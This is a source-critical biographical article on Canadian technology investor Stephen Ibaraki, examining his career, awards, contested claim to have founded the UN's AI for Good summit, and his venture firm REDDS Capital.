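# Stephen Ibaraki: career, role in AI for Good, and views on artificial intelligence

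## Early career, professional societies and honours

Stephen Ibaraki is a Canadian technology investor, interviewer and former computing teacher who chairs the venture firm REDDS Capital. He comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence mainly because many profiles name him as the founder of AI for Good, the United Nations programme on using AI for development, which opened with a summit in Geneva in June 2017. Before that, he spent decades teaching, consulting and volunteering for professional societies.

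Five organisations recur in that earlier career:

- The Canadian Information Processing Society (CIPS) is Canada's national association of computing professionals.
- The International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP) is a federation of national computing societies. It began in 1960 under UNESCO's auspices but is not a UN agency.
- The International Professional Practice Partnership (IP3) is the arm of IFIP that promotes common professional standards for computing workers.
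- The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is an international society of computer scientists and practitioners, and gives the Turing Award.
- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), in Geneva, is the UN agency for digital technologies.

Most of the public record of Ibaraki's life before 2010 is in two long documents on the CIPS website: *Career Profile* (2026), a list of 195 numbered entries, and *Stephen Ibaraki*, his page as a fellow of the society. Both are essentially his own account. Many links in *Career Profile* lead to files in a user folder named "sibar" on a private computer. The best outside source is a 2005 profile by the journalist Poonam Khanna for the trade newspaper Computing Canada, available on ITBusiness.ca. It relies on an interview with Ibaraki, so it is not fully independent, but it is two decades older and an editor was responsible for it.

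### Education and first jobs

Ibaraki was born in Kelowna, British Columbia, according to Kelowna Capital News' *Kelowna born innovation entrepreneur honoured by UN* (2016). He built a computer at age ten. Khanna described it in 2005 as an analogue computer, which calculates with continuous quantities such as voltages. The 2026 career summary calls it an "AI computer" but does not explain what it did that would count as AI.

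The only source for Ibaraki's education is his own account. According to the CIPS career summary, he attended Kelowna Secondary School and then, from 1973 to 1980, Okanagan College, where he studied physics, chemistry, accounting and engineering while working full time, and earned a diploma in science. He later took graduate mathematics, while teaching, at an institution identified only as "AU". The summary lists no completed bachelor's or master's degree. Neither Khanna's profile nor the Kelowna newspaper mentions any school, college or degree.

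His first paid job was as a general helper at a British Columbia company whose digital system for taking food orders often broke down. The company had been flying in a repairman from Calgary at $100 an hour, counted from when he boarded the plane. Khanna reported that Ibaraki taught himself the system from books and charged $25 an hour, when the minimum wage was a little over a dollar.

He then joined Datatech Systems, which processed data for municipalities, school boards, manufacturers and retailers. According to the career summary, he worked there from 1976 to 1986. He started as a data processing operator, rose to manager, moved into systems analysis and then asked to try sales, which surprised his managers. He was shy and rehearsed in front of relatives and the mirror. He also bet that he would make a sale in his first week, and won. During those years he approached local newspapers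 about a computer column and a local college about a computing course for the general public.

In the older account of Ibaraki's work at Datatech, Khanna credited him with a hardware device for monitoring a mainframe's performance and improving the efficiency of operations. The newer CIPS career summary describes it as a "mainframe accelerator" that made operations more than 100 times faster, but gives no benchmark or design to support the figure. According to the summary, he also founded and directed the company's microcomputer division. Khanna described Ibaraki's role more modestly, as writing a business development plan and developing applications for microcomputers.

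### Office products, Atomic Energy of Canada and teaching

The consulting work grew out of a speech. In September 1985 Ibaraki addressed the trade show of the Canadian Office Products Association in Calgary, and to go with the talk he wrote a guide of some 400 pages on where computers and software were heading. Typewriter and stationery dealers were only starting to see that their customers would want computers. ITBusiness.ca confirms both the speech and the guide, and Khanna traced his decision to become a full-time consultant to that invitation. Other details rest on the CIPS documents alone, among them a ten-year forecast covering more than 50 product areas and a fee of $1,000 an hour. (The fellow page makes the guide 600 pages long.)

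His work for Atomic Energy of Canada is the basis for a claim to a place in the history of AI. By his account, the state nuclear company hired him in 1987 to build a network of personal computers, with a medical database, for its trade in radiopharmaceuticals, the radioactive compounds that hospitals use in scans and treatment. He delivered a prototype in ten days, trained the staff, and stayed on as an adviser after the business became Nordion International. The description of the system as "the world's first application of AI in the nuclear industry" appears in a July 2020 IP3 news item reproduced on the CIPS fellow page.

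No independent source supports that. Khanna's 2005 profile, which covers his early work at some length, mentions neither Atomic Energy nor AI. More tellingly, an older entry on the fellow page itself describes the same job as a "micro-based critical services platform" and doesn't mention AI. None of the versions explains what the AI component was, such as whether it contained rules elicited from experts or what decisions it made. The best lead is an article in BC Business magazine, which both CIPS documents mention but neither quotes. The consulting job is plausible, but the priority claim first appears, as far as the dated entries show, more than thirty years later, and a reader has no way to test it.

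Ibaraki taught computing and business at Capilano College in British Columbia from January 1987 to December 2004, and also gave courses for the telephone company BC Tel and the British Columbia Institute of Technology. He was at Capilano for 18 years, so the 25 years of teaching in Khanna's profile must include some of the evening and corporate courses he taught before then. Much of his work at the college involved combining industry certificates with academic programmes. He led the college into teaching partnerships with the network software company Novell in 1993 and later with Microsoft, and designed the computer laboratories for them.

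The career summary quotes a 1994 draft report by CIPS accreditors, who inspected the college's computing programme and called Ibaraki "a role model by his peers and a mentor by his students". According to the report, he received the college's "Master Teacher" award in three of the previous five years. In the summary, someone has added the word "nomination" in brackets after "award". This is consistent with another entry, which says that a teacher could win only once and that Ibaraki won in 1988.

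Towards the end of this period he also spoke to corporate audiences. In April 2000 he gave ten briefings in two days at a London conference run by the publisher Xephon. That year he co-founded the company iGEN Knowledge Solutions, which he handed over in 2008.

### Posts in the computing societies

CIPS accredits computing programmes at universities and colleges and awards the Information Systems Professional (I.S.P.) designation, which Ibaraki received in 1991. Candidates can qualify with a computing degree followed by four years of documented practice, and senior experience can replace the degree. Ibaraki joined the society's national board in May 2005. A year later he was elected unopposed as vice-president, a post that led automatically to the presidency. He was president and chair of the board for 2007–08, the society's fiftieth anniversary year. The profiles quote a letter of congratulation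 that Prime Minister Stephen Harper wrote at the time, in which he praised CIPS rather than Ibaraki.

Ibaraki came to the ACM through Kelly Gotlieb, another founding fellow of CIPS, who encouraged him to join the ACM's professional development committee in 2008. The committee covers webinars, career resources, skills and mentoring for practitioners. Ibaraki chaired it from October 2011 to 2016, joined the Practitioner Board above it in January 2012 and became the board's co-chair in July 2016. In October 2020 he began another two-year term as committee chair. These dates come from the CIPS fellow page. *Stephen Ibaraki*, a biography on the website of the UN agency ITU, also lists him as a past chair of the Practitioner Board, though it reads like text that he supplied. The posts concern services to working programmers and managers, so holding them does not imply that he did research in computer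 science.

Ibaraki's work with IP3 led him towards the United Nations. IP3 aims to have professional certificates from one national society recognised in other countries, much as engineers' qualifications are. CIPS helped to start the partnership during his presidency. He advised it from 2007, worked on its business plan in 2009 and became its senior vice-president for strategic relations in July 2010. He joined the board in 2011 and became vice-chair that November. The career summary lists vice-chair and strategy roles "since 2008", but the fellow page's month-by-month entries are more reliable.

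In July 2010 he founded IP3's Global Industry Council, a group of executives, officials and academics meant to advise IFIP on what employers wanted from the profession. He became its acting chair in October 2011. The profiles overstate the Council's UN ties when they call it "UNESCO-sanctioned" or "UN-rooted". Those descriptions draw on IFIP's origins in 1960 and its consultative status with UNESCO, but the Council was set up half a century later.

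The Council's only identifiable publication is the *2020 Skills Assessment Report* of September 2015. The fellow page gives its title and date, but no findings and no example of a government or employer using it. Otherwise, the Council's work was mostly panels and consultations. Ibaraki ran a panel on what industry wants from computing professionals at IFIP's world congress in Brisbane in 2010, and he represented the Council and IP3 at UN consultations in New York in July and October 2015. Those consultations fed into a ten-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on access to digital technology. The July invitation describes "informal interactive consultations" for outside groups, so the later statement in Kelowna Capital News that he "spoke to the UN General Assembly" needs qualifying. According to the IFIP report that his profile quotes, Anne Miroux,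 a director at the UN's trade and development body, singled out his point about linking education to professional standards and suggested that he submit it to the negotiators.

### Honours and who gave them

Many of his awards come from societies in which he was active. In 2001 CIPS gave him its Gary Hadford Professional Achievement Award, which brought with it a place in the CIPS Hall of Fame. In May 2006 he became one of the society's nine founding fellows. The CIPS board, which he had joined the year before, had to approve the choice unanimously.

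The Information Technology Association of Canada, an industry group, and the federal department Industry Canada gave Ibaraki the IT Hero Award for bringing technology to a community. The fellow page dates the award to 2002 and the career summary to 2001. Trade-press coverage of teachers who won it goes back to July 2001, which makes 2001 more likely. In May 2002 the Network Professional Association gave him its first career achievement award at a trade show in Las Vegas, and he later joined its board.

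Computing Canada's lifetime achievement award, which Ibaraki received in December 2005, has the fullest public record of his honours. *A recipe for rising to the top*, an ITBusiness.ca editorial, praised him as someone who "runs directly into the fire". The fellow page describes him as the "only awardee in 35-years", which is misleading because nobody could have won the lifetime award before 2005. ITBusiness.ca reported that Computing Canada was launching the IT Leadership Awards that year, in six categories, though it had run an award for executives since 2002.

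Ibaraki received two international honours in 2016. The ITU, a UN agency, named him a WSIS Champion for the "Creation of the Global Industry Council". (The career summary dates this to 2018, but the fellow page and the newspaper both give 2016.) He also received the IFIP Silver Core, an award created in 1974 and named after the magnetic cores once used as computer memory. It usually goes to committee officers, congress organisers and editors of proceedings, but IFIP's president may also propose people for exceptional service. The outgoing and incoming presidents proposed Ibaraki on that basis, and the federation's general assembly agreed.

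IFIP gave Ibaraki its Silver Core award, and he was the only Canadian among eight recipients. Kelowna Capital News described a local entrepreneur as "honoured by UN" in its headline and called the prize the "UN Silver Core Award" in the line beneath, but the article's first sentence correctly names IFIP. Several of the article's other claims match the fellow page almost word for word, so it adds little independent confirmation.

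### Counting the Microsoft awards

Ibaraki first received Microsoft's Most Valuable Professional (MVP) award in January 2006, shortly after he began co-hosting a blog for IT managers with Microsoft Canada. Microsoft gives the award to people outside the company who share technical expertise with other users through writing, speaking, answering questions or running user groups. Each award is for a product area and lasts a year, and holders must show further contributions to receive it again. Ibaraki's early categories included Windows Server and Windows Live, and his category has been AI since July 2018. Microsoft's directory page, *Stephen Ibaraki*, credits him with "20 years in the program". This is firm evidence of long service to Microsoft's user community, but an MVP award in AI does not certify research or engineering in the field.

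His profiles give several totals, which look inconsistent until one sets them side by side.

| Date of the text | MVP awards | All Microsoft awards |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 14 | 17 |
| July 2020 | 15 | 18 |
| April 2023 | 17 | 20 |
| 2026 | 20 | 23 |

The difference is always three, which the ITU biography explains by listing "3 global gold awards" separately from 14 MVP awards. Two of these can be traced to Microsoft's marketing arm, which thanked him for supporting user groups in 2007–08 and again in 2008–09, when he was helping to start an international association of such groups with the company's backing. The CIPS documents do not identify a third.

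One entry in the career summary counts 21 MVP awards instead of 20, probably because he received two in 2017, one in January and one in July. Microsoft had apparently moved its award year. He therefore has 21 certificates from 20 calendar years, January 2006 to July 2025. Eight of the awards, from 2018 to 2025–26, are in AI.

The rankings in his profiles are less reliable than the totals. Microsoft chose Ibaraki and four other MVPs for publicity around its 2007 summit. A later entry in the CIPS career summary describes this as a place in the "Top 2" out of more than 100 million IT workers, but Microsoft never ranked that population.

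## His part in starting the AI for Good summit

Many biographies call Ibaraki the founder of AI for Good. At least two other people also have founding titles, and the organisations that ran the first summit don't mention him in their accounts of its history. The most useful evidence dates from 2016 and 2017, before the event was well known enough for such a title to carry much prestige.

### From a prize to a summit

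The earliest dated step came in February 2016, when XPRIZE, a US foundation that runs prize contests, joined with IBM to offer $5 million to teams that used AI on large social problems. Vanian (2016), in *IBM To Hold $5 Million Watson Artificial Intelligence Contest*, reported the plan on 17 February. That August, XPRIZE and the ITU signed a partnership agreement. According to XPRIZE, the ITU would propose judges, suggest datasets and test environments, and offer mentors to the teams. The announcement, from early September, does not mention a summit, but it invites readers to a series of ITU talks on AI that Ibaraki would moderate that autumn. He was therefore working with the ITU by the time the partnership became public.

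The talks began on 26 October in Hammamet, Tunisia, during the assembly where ITU members plan their standards work every four years. ITU (2016) listed three speakers: Neil Sahota of IBM's Watson group; Mike Hinchey, an Irish software researcher who was president of IFIP by that December; and Thomas Wiegand, a Berlin professor and a pioneer of video compression. The person who introduced Ibaraki called him a futurist, a writer and "a supporter of the ITU". In his opening talk, Ibaraki matched uses of AI to the 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members adopted in 2015 to meet by 2030. For example, satellite images could help map poverty, and machine learning could extend scarce medical expertise to remote places.

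When the panel ended, Ibaraki gave the floor to the ITU's "deputy director", who announced a three-day event on AI for social good in July 2017. The transcript, ITU's *World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly Artificial Intelligence Talks* (2016), does not name the deputy director, but Reinhard Scholl held that post in the ITU's standards bureau. XPRIZE's *A.I. Standards* (2016), written the same week, describes a two-day event that the ITU would host with the AI prize. The plan was therefore public by late October, though the details were not yet settled.

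Two more AI sessions followed in Bangkok in November, at the ITU's Telecom World event and at its academic conference, Kaleidoscope. Kelowna Capital News reported that Ibaraki chaired both, and the ITU's closing slides confirm that he chaired the Kaleidoscope session. Its subject was whether AI would be a "friendly companion or threatening conqueror", according to ITU's *Jules Verne's corner*. In *AI future*, one panellist, Chongstitvatana (2016), called AI "a boon for humanity".

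On 21 December the Kelowna newspaper reported that Ibaraki was "currently organizing" the ITU's first conference on AI and that the XPRIZE contest had made him an ambassador. The article probably relied on what he told the paper, but it appeared almost six months before the summit, so he did not attach himself to the event afterwards. Early in 2017 the ITU's magazine devoted an issue to the subject. That issue, ITU's *AI for social good* (2017), opens with an editorial by Houlin Zhao, then the agency's secretary-general, followed by Ibaraki's article on AI and the development goals.

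The summit took place in Geneva from 7 to 9 June 2017. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit 2017* names the ITU and XPRIZE as organisers, with other UN agencies as partners. ITU's *Steering Committee* lists three members: Amir Banifatemi, who ran XPRIZE's AI prize; Scholl, for the ITU; and Ibaraki, the only one who worked for neither organiser. On the first morning Ibaraki moderated the half-hour welcome session, which included a video message from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. He then introduced Rupert Stadler, the head of the carmaker Audi. Ibaraki's name appears nowhere else on the three-day schedule in ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017).

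ITU's *Closing Session* (2017) records the organisers thanking their colleagues on the last afternoon. Marcus Shingles, XPRIZE's chief executive, asked for applause for Scholl, whom he called "instrumental to the event". He then pointed out Ibaraki, without giving a reason, and Banifatemi, whom he called "critical in pulling this together", and thanked all three. Zhao thanked the committees that had helped to organise the event, "in particular" Banifatemi and Ibaraki.

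Neither man called anyone a founder. Shingles didn't say why he was thanking Ibaraki, but that may mean little, since he was thanking people informally and handing out a backpack as he went. It matters more that the heads of both organising bodies singled Ibaraki out from many staff, sponsors and speakers when they had no obvious need to promote him.

### The competing accounts of the origin

*The summit of AI for social good*, published by IT World Canada in June 2017, makes the fullest case that Ibaraki originated the summit. Its author, Dave O'Leary, was a founding managing partner of Ibaraki's investment firm, REDDS, and a director of the Global Industry Council, which Ibaraki had founded. The author note lists both positions, but the article itself mentions that Ibaraki wrote for IT World and not that he and O'Leary were business partners.

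O'Leary traced the summit to July 2015, when Ibaraki raised AI during a UN review in New York, and to a briefing Ibaraki arranged that October for the technology heads of UN agencies. In May 2016 Ibaraki met with the ITU to discuss AI and the development goals. He later introduced the AI prize and the ITU to each other because he saw how they could help each other. He then drew on his contacts in the ACM, IFIP, the engineering society IEEE and a US financial trade group to find experts. In April 2017 he gave a briefing at UN headquarters in New York.

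The article tends to exaggerate. O'Leary wrote that the summit reached more than 300 million people and "meaningfully" affected 7.2 billion, close to everyone then alive. At the closing session, Zhao reported 470 speakers and participants, nearly 5,000 online viewers and perhaps 100 million people who had come across the event in the media. O'Leary also credited the leadership of Shingles, Zhao and Chaesub Lee, the director of the ITU's standards bureau. He first called Ibaraki, his partner, "a key contributor" and later used the word "founder".

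Parts of O'Leary's story fit the independent record. In September 2016, within days of the ITU announcement, IFIP announced an agreement to support the AI prize. According to XPRIZE (2016), IFIP would propose judges and find mentors, much as the ITU had promised. Ibaraki held a senior post in IFIP's professional standards arm and was about to chair the ITU's talks, so he could plausibly have been a go-between. But neither announcement credits him with arranging an agreement.

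A match in wording is also some evidence of his role. According to the ITU transcript, he said in Hammamet that AI could draw on new data about "sentiment behavior, human health, commerce, communications, migration". The ITU's description of the summit has the same unusual list in the same order. He may have written the passage, or ITU staff may have drafted both versions. Either way, he was presenting the summit's rationale in public more than seven months before it opened.

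XPRIZE has the stronger claim to having started the summit if its prize counts as part of the summit's history. *AI For Good Global Summit 2017*, published by AI Commons, a non-profit network that promotes shared AI resources, begins with XPRIZE designing the prize in 2015 and announcing it at the TED conference. In this account, a meeting between the leaders of XPRIZE and the ITU in early 2016 then "formed the foundation" of the summit. AI Commons' *AI For Good Global Summit* also places the partnership before the decision to hold a gathering. XPRIZE gave a similar account in an article on the ITU website from around 2019, in which the two organizations "co-create and launch" the event.

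Dated evidence supports this version's account of the prize and the partnership, and XPRIZE did much of the work. But its source also has a stake in the story. The 2017 page is unsigned, and its author expresses pride at having chaired the summit's "design and programming". That fits Banifatemi, the prize lead, who appears in an ITU list of participants as chair of the programme committee. Writing about five years after the event, the author thanked twelve people by name but not Ibaraki, who had sat on the three-man steering committee.

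The ITU treats AI for Good as its own programme, which it established in 2017. According to ITU's *About us*, the "spark" came from its collaboration with the AI prize. The page calls Frederic Werner, the agency's head of strategic engagement, a "co-creator" of the summit and says Banifatemi "co-founded" the wider movement. GZERO Media (2025) introduced Werner as the summit's co-founder.

The best argument for giving the ITU most of the credit is that the invitations to other UN bodies depended on it, and no outside volunteer could have given the event the same standing. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told the closing session that the ITU had achieved "a near miracle" in bringing the agencies together, which he had tried and failed to do. Zhao's opening speech, transcribed in ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), helps explain why the agencies took part. Guterres had telephoned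 him in February to ask for briefings on AI, and the heads of UN agencies discussed the subject in March. Guterres also postponed work on a proposed AI advisory committee until after the summit.

But the ITU also hosts a biography of Ibaraki that lists him as "Founder AI for Good Global Summit". Ibaraki, Werner and Banifatemi therefore all have founding titles on the agency's website, which doesn't explain how the titles relate to each other.

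### What the word "founder" covers

The accounts conflict on one fact, which is how XPRIZE and the ITU came together. O'Leary says Ibaraki introduced them some time after May 2016. AI Commons says their leaders met early that year, and if they did, his introduction cannot have started the relationship. Neither source gives an exact date for the meeting or names the attendees, and the August agreement is consistent with both accounts. "Early 2016" may also be a loose recollection, in which case Ibaraki's introduction could have led to the leaders' meeting.

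Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "founder" means. If it means whoever provided the institution, the founders were the ITU and XPRIZE, not Ibaraki. The evidence is too thin to pick one person as the source of the idea. XPRIZE was already linking its prize to the development goals in September 2016, and an ITU official announced the event. O'Leary gives earlier dates for Ibaraki, but they refer to talks about AI in general that included no proposal for a summit.

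Ibaraki's claim is strongest for recruiting people. Stadler, the opening keynote speaker, had invited him to join Audi's think tank on AI and society. Vicki Hanson, who spoke that afternoon, was president of the ACM, where Ibaraki co-chaired the board for practitioners. Sahota, who had been on the Hammamet panel, spoke on the third day. Wiegand, also from that panel, spoke on the second, but the ITU already knew him from its video standards. These connections fit with outreach, the one specific duty in Ibaraki's title, but they don't prove that he issued the invitations, and Banifatemi chaired the programme committee.

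The title "founder chair outreach" in his IT World Canada author profile is ambiguous. It could mean that he founded the summit and chaired its outreach, or only that he was the first person to chair outreach. His ITU biography lists him as "founder and chairman outreach", which implies two separate roles. The same biography gives his role at the ITU's research journal, ICT Discoveries, as "founding chairman outreach", which describes the first holder of a post. Shorter biographies drop the distinction. One from the conference company Terrapinn describes him as "Founder of the UN ITU AI FOR GOOD initiative", which covers everything the ITU has built since 2017.

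By contrast, XPRIZE's biography of Ibaraki lists him as chair of the 2016 AI events but not as a founder of the summit. The biography may have been written before the summit, so the omission is weak evidence. Records from the time support calling him one of three principal organisers, and "co-founder" is fair if Banifatemi is also given that title. The claim that he was the sole founder rests on his own profiles and an article by his business partner.

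### His appearances at the United Nations

According to Ibaraki's profile, he was also the first to bring AI to the UN. O'Leary writes more narrowly that Ibaraki "introduced AI into the review process", meaning the WSIS review, in July 2015. The broader claim is wrong, because governments had already held a UN meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014.

Russell's own experience is a second counterexample. He told the 2017 closing session about his work with the UN-linked nuclear test-ban organisation in Vienna on detecting possible secret explosions in worldwide seismic data. The contract alone took two years to negotiate, so the contact must have begun by June 2015. Ibaraki may have been the first to raise AI within the WSIS review, but even that lacks independent support, and the IFIP report on the consultations highlighted his point about education instead.

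O'Leary wrote that the "President of the UN" invited Ibaraki to the review "with the general assembly". O'Leary presumably meant the president of the General Assembly, since the UN itself has no president. The July consultation was also not a speech to the full Assembly in formal session.

His appearance in October 2017 was closer to the Assembly's own work. He joined a panel at a joint meeting of the UN's Economic and Social Council and the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions. He was a guest expert at a committee meeting, though it was a serious platform because all member states sit on the Second Committee. His ITU biography describes the occasion accurately, including the title "Future of Everything".

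On 15 June 2017, six days after the summit closed, Ibaraki also spoke at ITU headquarters in a session on how the private sector could support the development goals. His slides, *AI Trends and SDGs* (Ibaraki, 2017), present the talk as a briefing by his investment firm.

### After the first summit

In June 2017 AI for Good was still a single conference, and it was uncertain what would follow. Shingles suggested tying the next step to an XPRIZE project on housing, and perhaps adding blockchain and gene editing to the theme. The ITU instead made it an annual summit and, after the pandemic forced it online in March 2020, a year-round programme. By 2026, according to the ITU, more than 50 UN bodies were partners, Switzerland was co-convenor, and the community had over 37,000 "active contributors" in more than 180 countries. A resolution that ITU members adopted in 2022 guides the work. The programme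 now includes free AI courses, help for countries assessing their readiness for AI, a youth robotics contest and a start-up competition. The Stimson Center (2025), a US think tank, called the summit the UN's leading annual forum on using AI for development. The 2025 programme on the ITU site listed officials, company heads and celebrities, including Marc Benioff of Salesforce and the musician will.i.am.

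Ibaraki was still involved in 2018, when he and the mathematician Roger Penrose spoke in a summit session moderated by Scholl. Digital Watch's *AI for good global summit* describes him as "founder, AI for Good Committee", a narrower title than most of his biographies use. He spoke about cryptocurrency, augmented reality and the shrinking lifespan of companies, which he put at 61 years in the 1950s and 15 years in 2018.

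He also became one of several vice-chairs of the focus group on AI for health, which the ITU and the World Health Organization set up in 2018 and Wiegand chaired. ITU focus groups are temporary bodies, open to non-members, that do preparatory work for standards but cannot adopt them. This one produced a framework for AI in health, which AI Commons counts among the summit's concrete results. How much of the group's technical work Ibaraki did is not clear from his title.

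His other continuing role, listed on his own website, was as a judge for the Innovation Factory. Start-ups in this contest pitch AI products related to the development goals, and the programme offers them mentoring and introductions to investors and business partners. Judging suits a venture investor, but it does not necessarily involve helping to run the programme.

The ITU's account of the people behind AI for Good lists Banifatemi as an outside curator, but does not list Ibaraki as a curator or a member of staff. It also mentions no role for him in organising the 2025 or 2026 summits.

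## REDDS Capital, advisory posts and the trillion-dollar figures

Ibaraki's main business is REDDS Capital, a small venture firm that buys stakes in young technology companies. He has also sat on advisory bodies for bankers, chief executives, a UN agency and the Canadian government. His profiles link this work to sums of up to $100 trillion, but nearly all of that money belongs to other people.

### How the firm works

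The CIPS fellow page lists three REDDS entities in an undated entry among entries from 2018. American venture funds are usually set up this way.

REDDS Technology Fund I LP is the limited partnership that holds the money. Its outside investors, the limited partners, can lose no more than they commit but do not choose the companies it backs. The general partner, REDDS GP LLC, chooses the companies, controls the fund and is legally responsible for it. REDDS Venture Investment Partners LLC is the management company, which typically employs the staff and finds and checks start-ups day to day. In most venture funds, the management company receives about 2% of the committed money each year, and the general partner keeps about 20% of any profit. The entry does not give REDDS's terms or the fund's size.

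Ibaraki is managing general partner and chairs the board and the investment committee, the group that normally approves each purchase. He therefore has a real but shared say over the fund's money. Altss' *REDDS Capital*, an entry in a commercial investor database, lists Elim Kay as co-chair, Ronald Shon as founding managing partner and Shon's son Jeff as chief executive and chief operating officer. Ronald Shon also runs a property group that owns Cathedral Place in Vancouver. TeaserClub's *REDDS Capital* adds Andy Chen and Sherry Chen as general partners. Another general partner, the engineer Joanne Wong, leads start-up vetting, according to Beyond The Billion's *REDDS Capital*, a directory entry from a campaign for investment in companies founded by women.

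REDDS calls its method "open innovation venture capital". Open innovation is a management term for companies taking in outside ideas instead of relying on their own laboratories. According to Altss, the partners use their positions in engineering and business societies to hear of promising start-ups early. They invest, then introduce each start-up to large companies that need what it makes. A large customer brings in sales and makes it easier to find the next investor. In the best case, the customer buys the start-up and the fund makes a profit. The fellow page calls the executives in the partners' networks "targeted acquirers".

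The idea is sensible, but there is little evidence of how well it has worked. Altss notes that no acquisition resulting from it can be independently verified. Pipeseed's *REDDS Capital*, from another investor database, reports one exit (a sale or stock-market listing that lets an investor cash out) but does not name the company.

Two of the firm's own figures should be read with caution. The fellow page credits the partners, their advisers and "related networks" with $80 billion in past financings and exits, including deals for China Unicom. Given the firm's size, most of that total must come from earlier careers and other people's deals. According to the same page, REDDS considers fewer than 0.001% of the start-ups it sees. It has invested in at least ten, so its staff, which Preqin's *REDDS Capital* puts at ten, would have to have seen more than a million.

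### When it began

REDDS existed by December 2016, when Kelowna Capital News called Ibaraki the founding managing partner of REDDS Venture Investment Partners in Vancouver, a name the management company still uses. The firm co-sponsored a finance forum in Shanghai in July 2017, and a UN invitation for that October addressed him as founding managing partner of "REDDS Vancouver, Canada". His own profile dates the role to March 2015, though no outside record goes back that far. TeaserClub and Altss both say that REDDS began in 2018 in Irvine, California, which is too late for the firm as a whole.

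The partners most likely worked under the REDDS name from 2015 or 2016 and set up the Californian fund in 2018, the year of its first recorded deal. A securities filing could confirm this or rule it out. American funds that raise money privately normally send the Securities and Exchange Commission a Form D, which states when the fund was formed, who runs it and how much it has raised, but neither database cites one.

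### Size and investments

Beyond The Billion lists REDDS as managing under $25 million, the only figure it gives for the firm's size. At the usual 2% management fee, a $25 million fund would bring in $500,000 a year, or $50,000 each for ten people, so most of the partners presumably have other income.

TeaserClub records 12 investments between 2018 and 2022. Pipeseed reports "more than 11 startups", but its percentages by country fit 11 investments, with the South Korean company Mind AI counted twice. Both lists cover the same ten companies, half of them Israeli.

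| Company | Country | Business | Year of investment | Whole round, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind AI | South Korea | AI that reasons in natural language | 2018, 2019 | |
| HealthChain | Canada | Software for prescribing medicines | 2019 | |
| Track160 | Israel | Camera tracking of footballers | 2019 | $5 million |
| Toda.Network | United States | Blockchain payments | 2020 | |
| Yoom | Israel | Three-dimensional video | 2020 | $4 million |
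| D-ID | Israel | AI-generated video | 2020 | $13.5 million |
| Vesttoo | Israel | Marketplace for insurance risk | 2020 | |
| DarwinAI | Canada | Tools for building and explaining neural networks | 2020, 2021 | |
| Analog Computation Enterprise | United States | Circuits for signal processing and AI | 2022 | |
| Resonai | Israel | Digital copies of buildings | 2022 | $20 million |

The last column shows the total that all investors put into each round. Resonai's $20 million, for instance, is nearly as much as the upper limit of what REDDS manages, so most of it probably came from others. Neither database gives REDDS's share of any round. Pipeseed lists REDDS as the leader of two rounds, which usually means negotiating the price and terms on behalf of the other investors. Startupim's *REDDS Capital*, which covers only four of the companies, also lists two.

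The portfolio matches the firm's own description. Nearly all the companies sell to businesses, and most use AI. But the latest investment in either list was in Resonai, in October 2022. Startupim still classed REDDS as active in June 2026, and TechConnect World's undated biography of Joanne Wong describes it as a firm that invests. Databases miss small private deals, so the gap does not prove that REDDS has stopped investing. It may also have spent most of its first fund and now be managing its existing investments.

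### The advisory posts

The largest sums relate to Ibaraki's post at the Financial Services Roundtable, a Washington lobby group for about 100 heads of American banks, insurers and other finance companies. According to the CIPS fellow page, the Roundtable took him on as an adviser in March 2016 and then made him founding chair of its technology advisory council. The council was to look at technologies five to ten years ahead, such as blockchain and biometrics, and to help prepare the Fintech Ideas Festival, an invitation-only meeting for chief executives.

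The first festival took place in San Francisco in January 2017. SmartBrief's *FinTech Ideas Festival hits the sweet spot* (2017) describes talks by the heads of Lyft, PayPal and State Farm but does not mention Ibaraki. The omission proves little, because the article is a selection of personal highlights. Ibaraki spoke on a panel about the future of finance on the second day. According to the fellow page, the head of the Roundtable's technology group introduced him there as a "tremendous help" and said that many of those present had come through his connections. The evidence best supports his role in finding people, as it does for the Geneva summit five months later.

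His profiles go further and call him the festival's founder. They also say the chief executives invested in all the technologies and start-ups he had identified for them in 2015. But by his own dates, he only started advising the Roundtable in 2016, and the profiles give no start-up, buyer or amount for these investments.

Ibaraki spoke at the March 2019 annual conference of YPO, a worldwide membership network for chief executives. That spring he became founding chair of the advisory board for YPO's first European Impact Summit, on using business for social ends. He helped to plan the programme and gave talks at the summit on 19–21 October 2020. The board's remit later widened beyond Europe, and a global summit followed in February 2023. According to the fellow page, he continued as chair into 2024.

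Ibaraki had a looser advisory role at the UN World Food Programme. The agency's Munich-based Innovation Accelerator, started in 2015, finds new ideas for fighting hunger, funds trials and helps the successful ones grow. In 2018 he accepted an invitation to be a founding member of its Innovation Advisory Council, a group of investors, entrepreneurs and executives who offer strategic advice. He spoke about innovation and ethics at the council's meeting in Munich in February 2020. The accelerator reports reaching 132.4 million people in 2025, but no evidence links a particular project to his advice.

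The Canadian post had the most direct connection to public money. Under the Venture Capital Catalyst Initiative, the federal government invests alongside private investors in venture funds, which then choose the companies. *Renewed Venture Capital Catalyst Initiative (Renewed VCCI)*, published by BDC, the state development bank that manages the investments, puts the programme at up to C$450 million in three streams. Ibaraki's profile places him on the selection committee for the "inclusive growth" stream, which backs funds that invest in women and other founders who receive little venture capital.

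That stream was worth C$50 million. *Ottawa picks five more funds to invest in underrepresented founders* (McIntyre, 2024) reports that the stream paid for two groups of five funds, the second of which included Raven Indigenous Capital Partners and Amplify Capital. *Minister Valdez announces new investments to help diverse entrepreneurs grow their businesses* (Government of Canada, 2023) says that experts from the development bank and the industry ministry took part in the selection alongside the private-sector committee. Ibaraki was on the committee by January 2023, but his profile does not show whether he stayed for both rounds. A shorter version of his biography labels the post "Fund of Funds", which is also the name of a different stream.

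### Which posts are current in 2026

Ibaraki still chairs REDDS, which Microsoft's directory lists as his employer. He is also a director of the Garibay Institute, which works on soft power and public diplomacy. The institute's *Stephen Ibaraki* is undated but credits him with 23 Microsoft awards, a total he reached only recently.

Whether he still holds the YPO post is less certain. Altss lists him as the current chair of the Impact Advisory Board, but the entry may be out of date, because it also places him on the ACM's Practitioner Board, where his own profile shows his last term ending in 2022. The Microsoft page calls him the YPO board's founder, which doesn't show whether he still chairs it.

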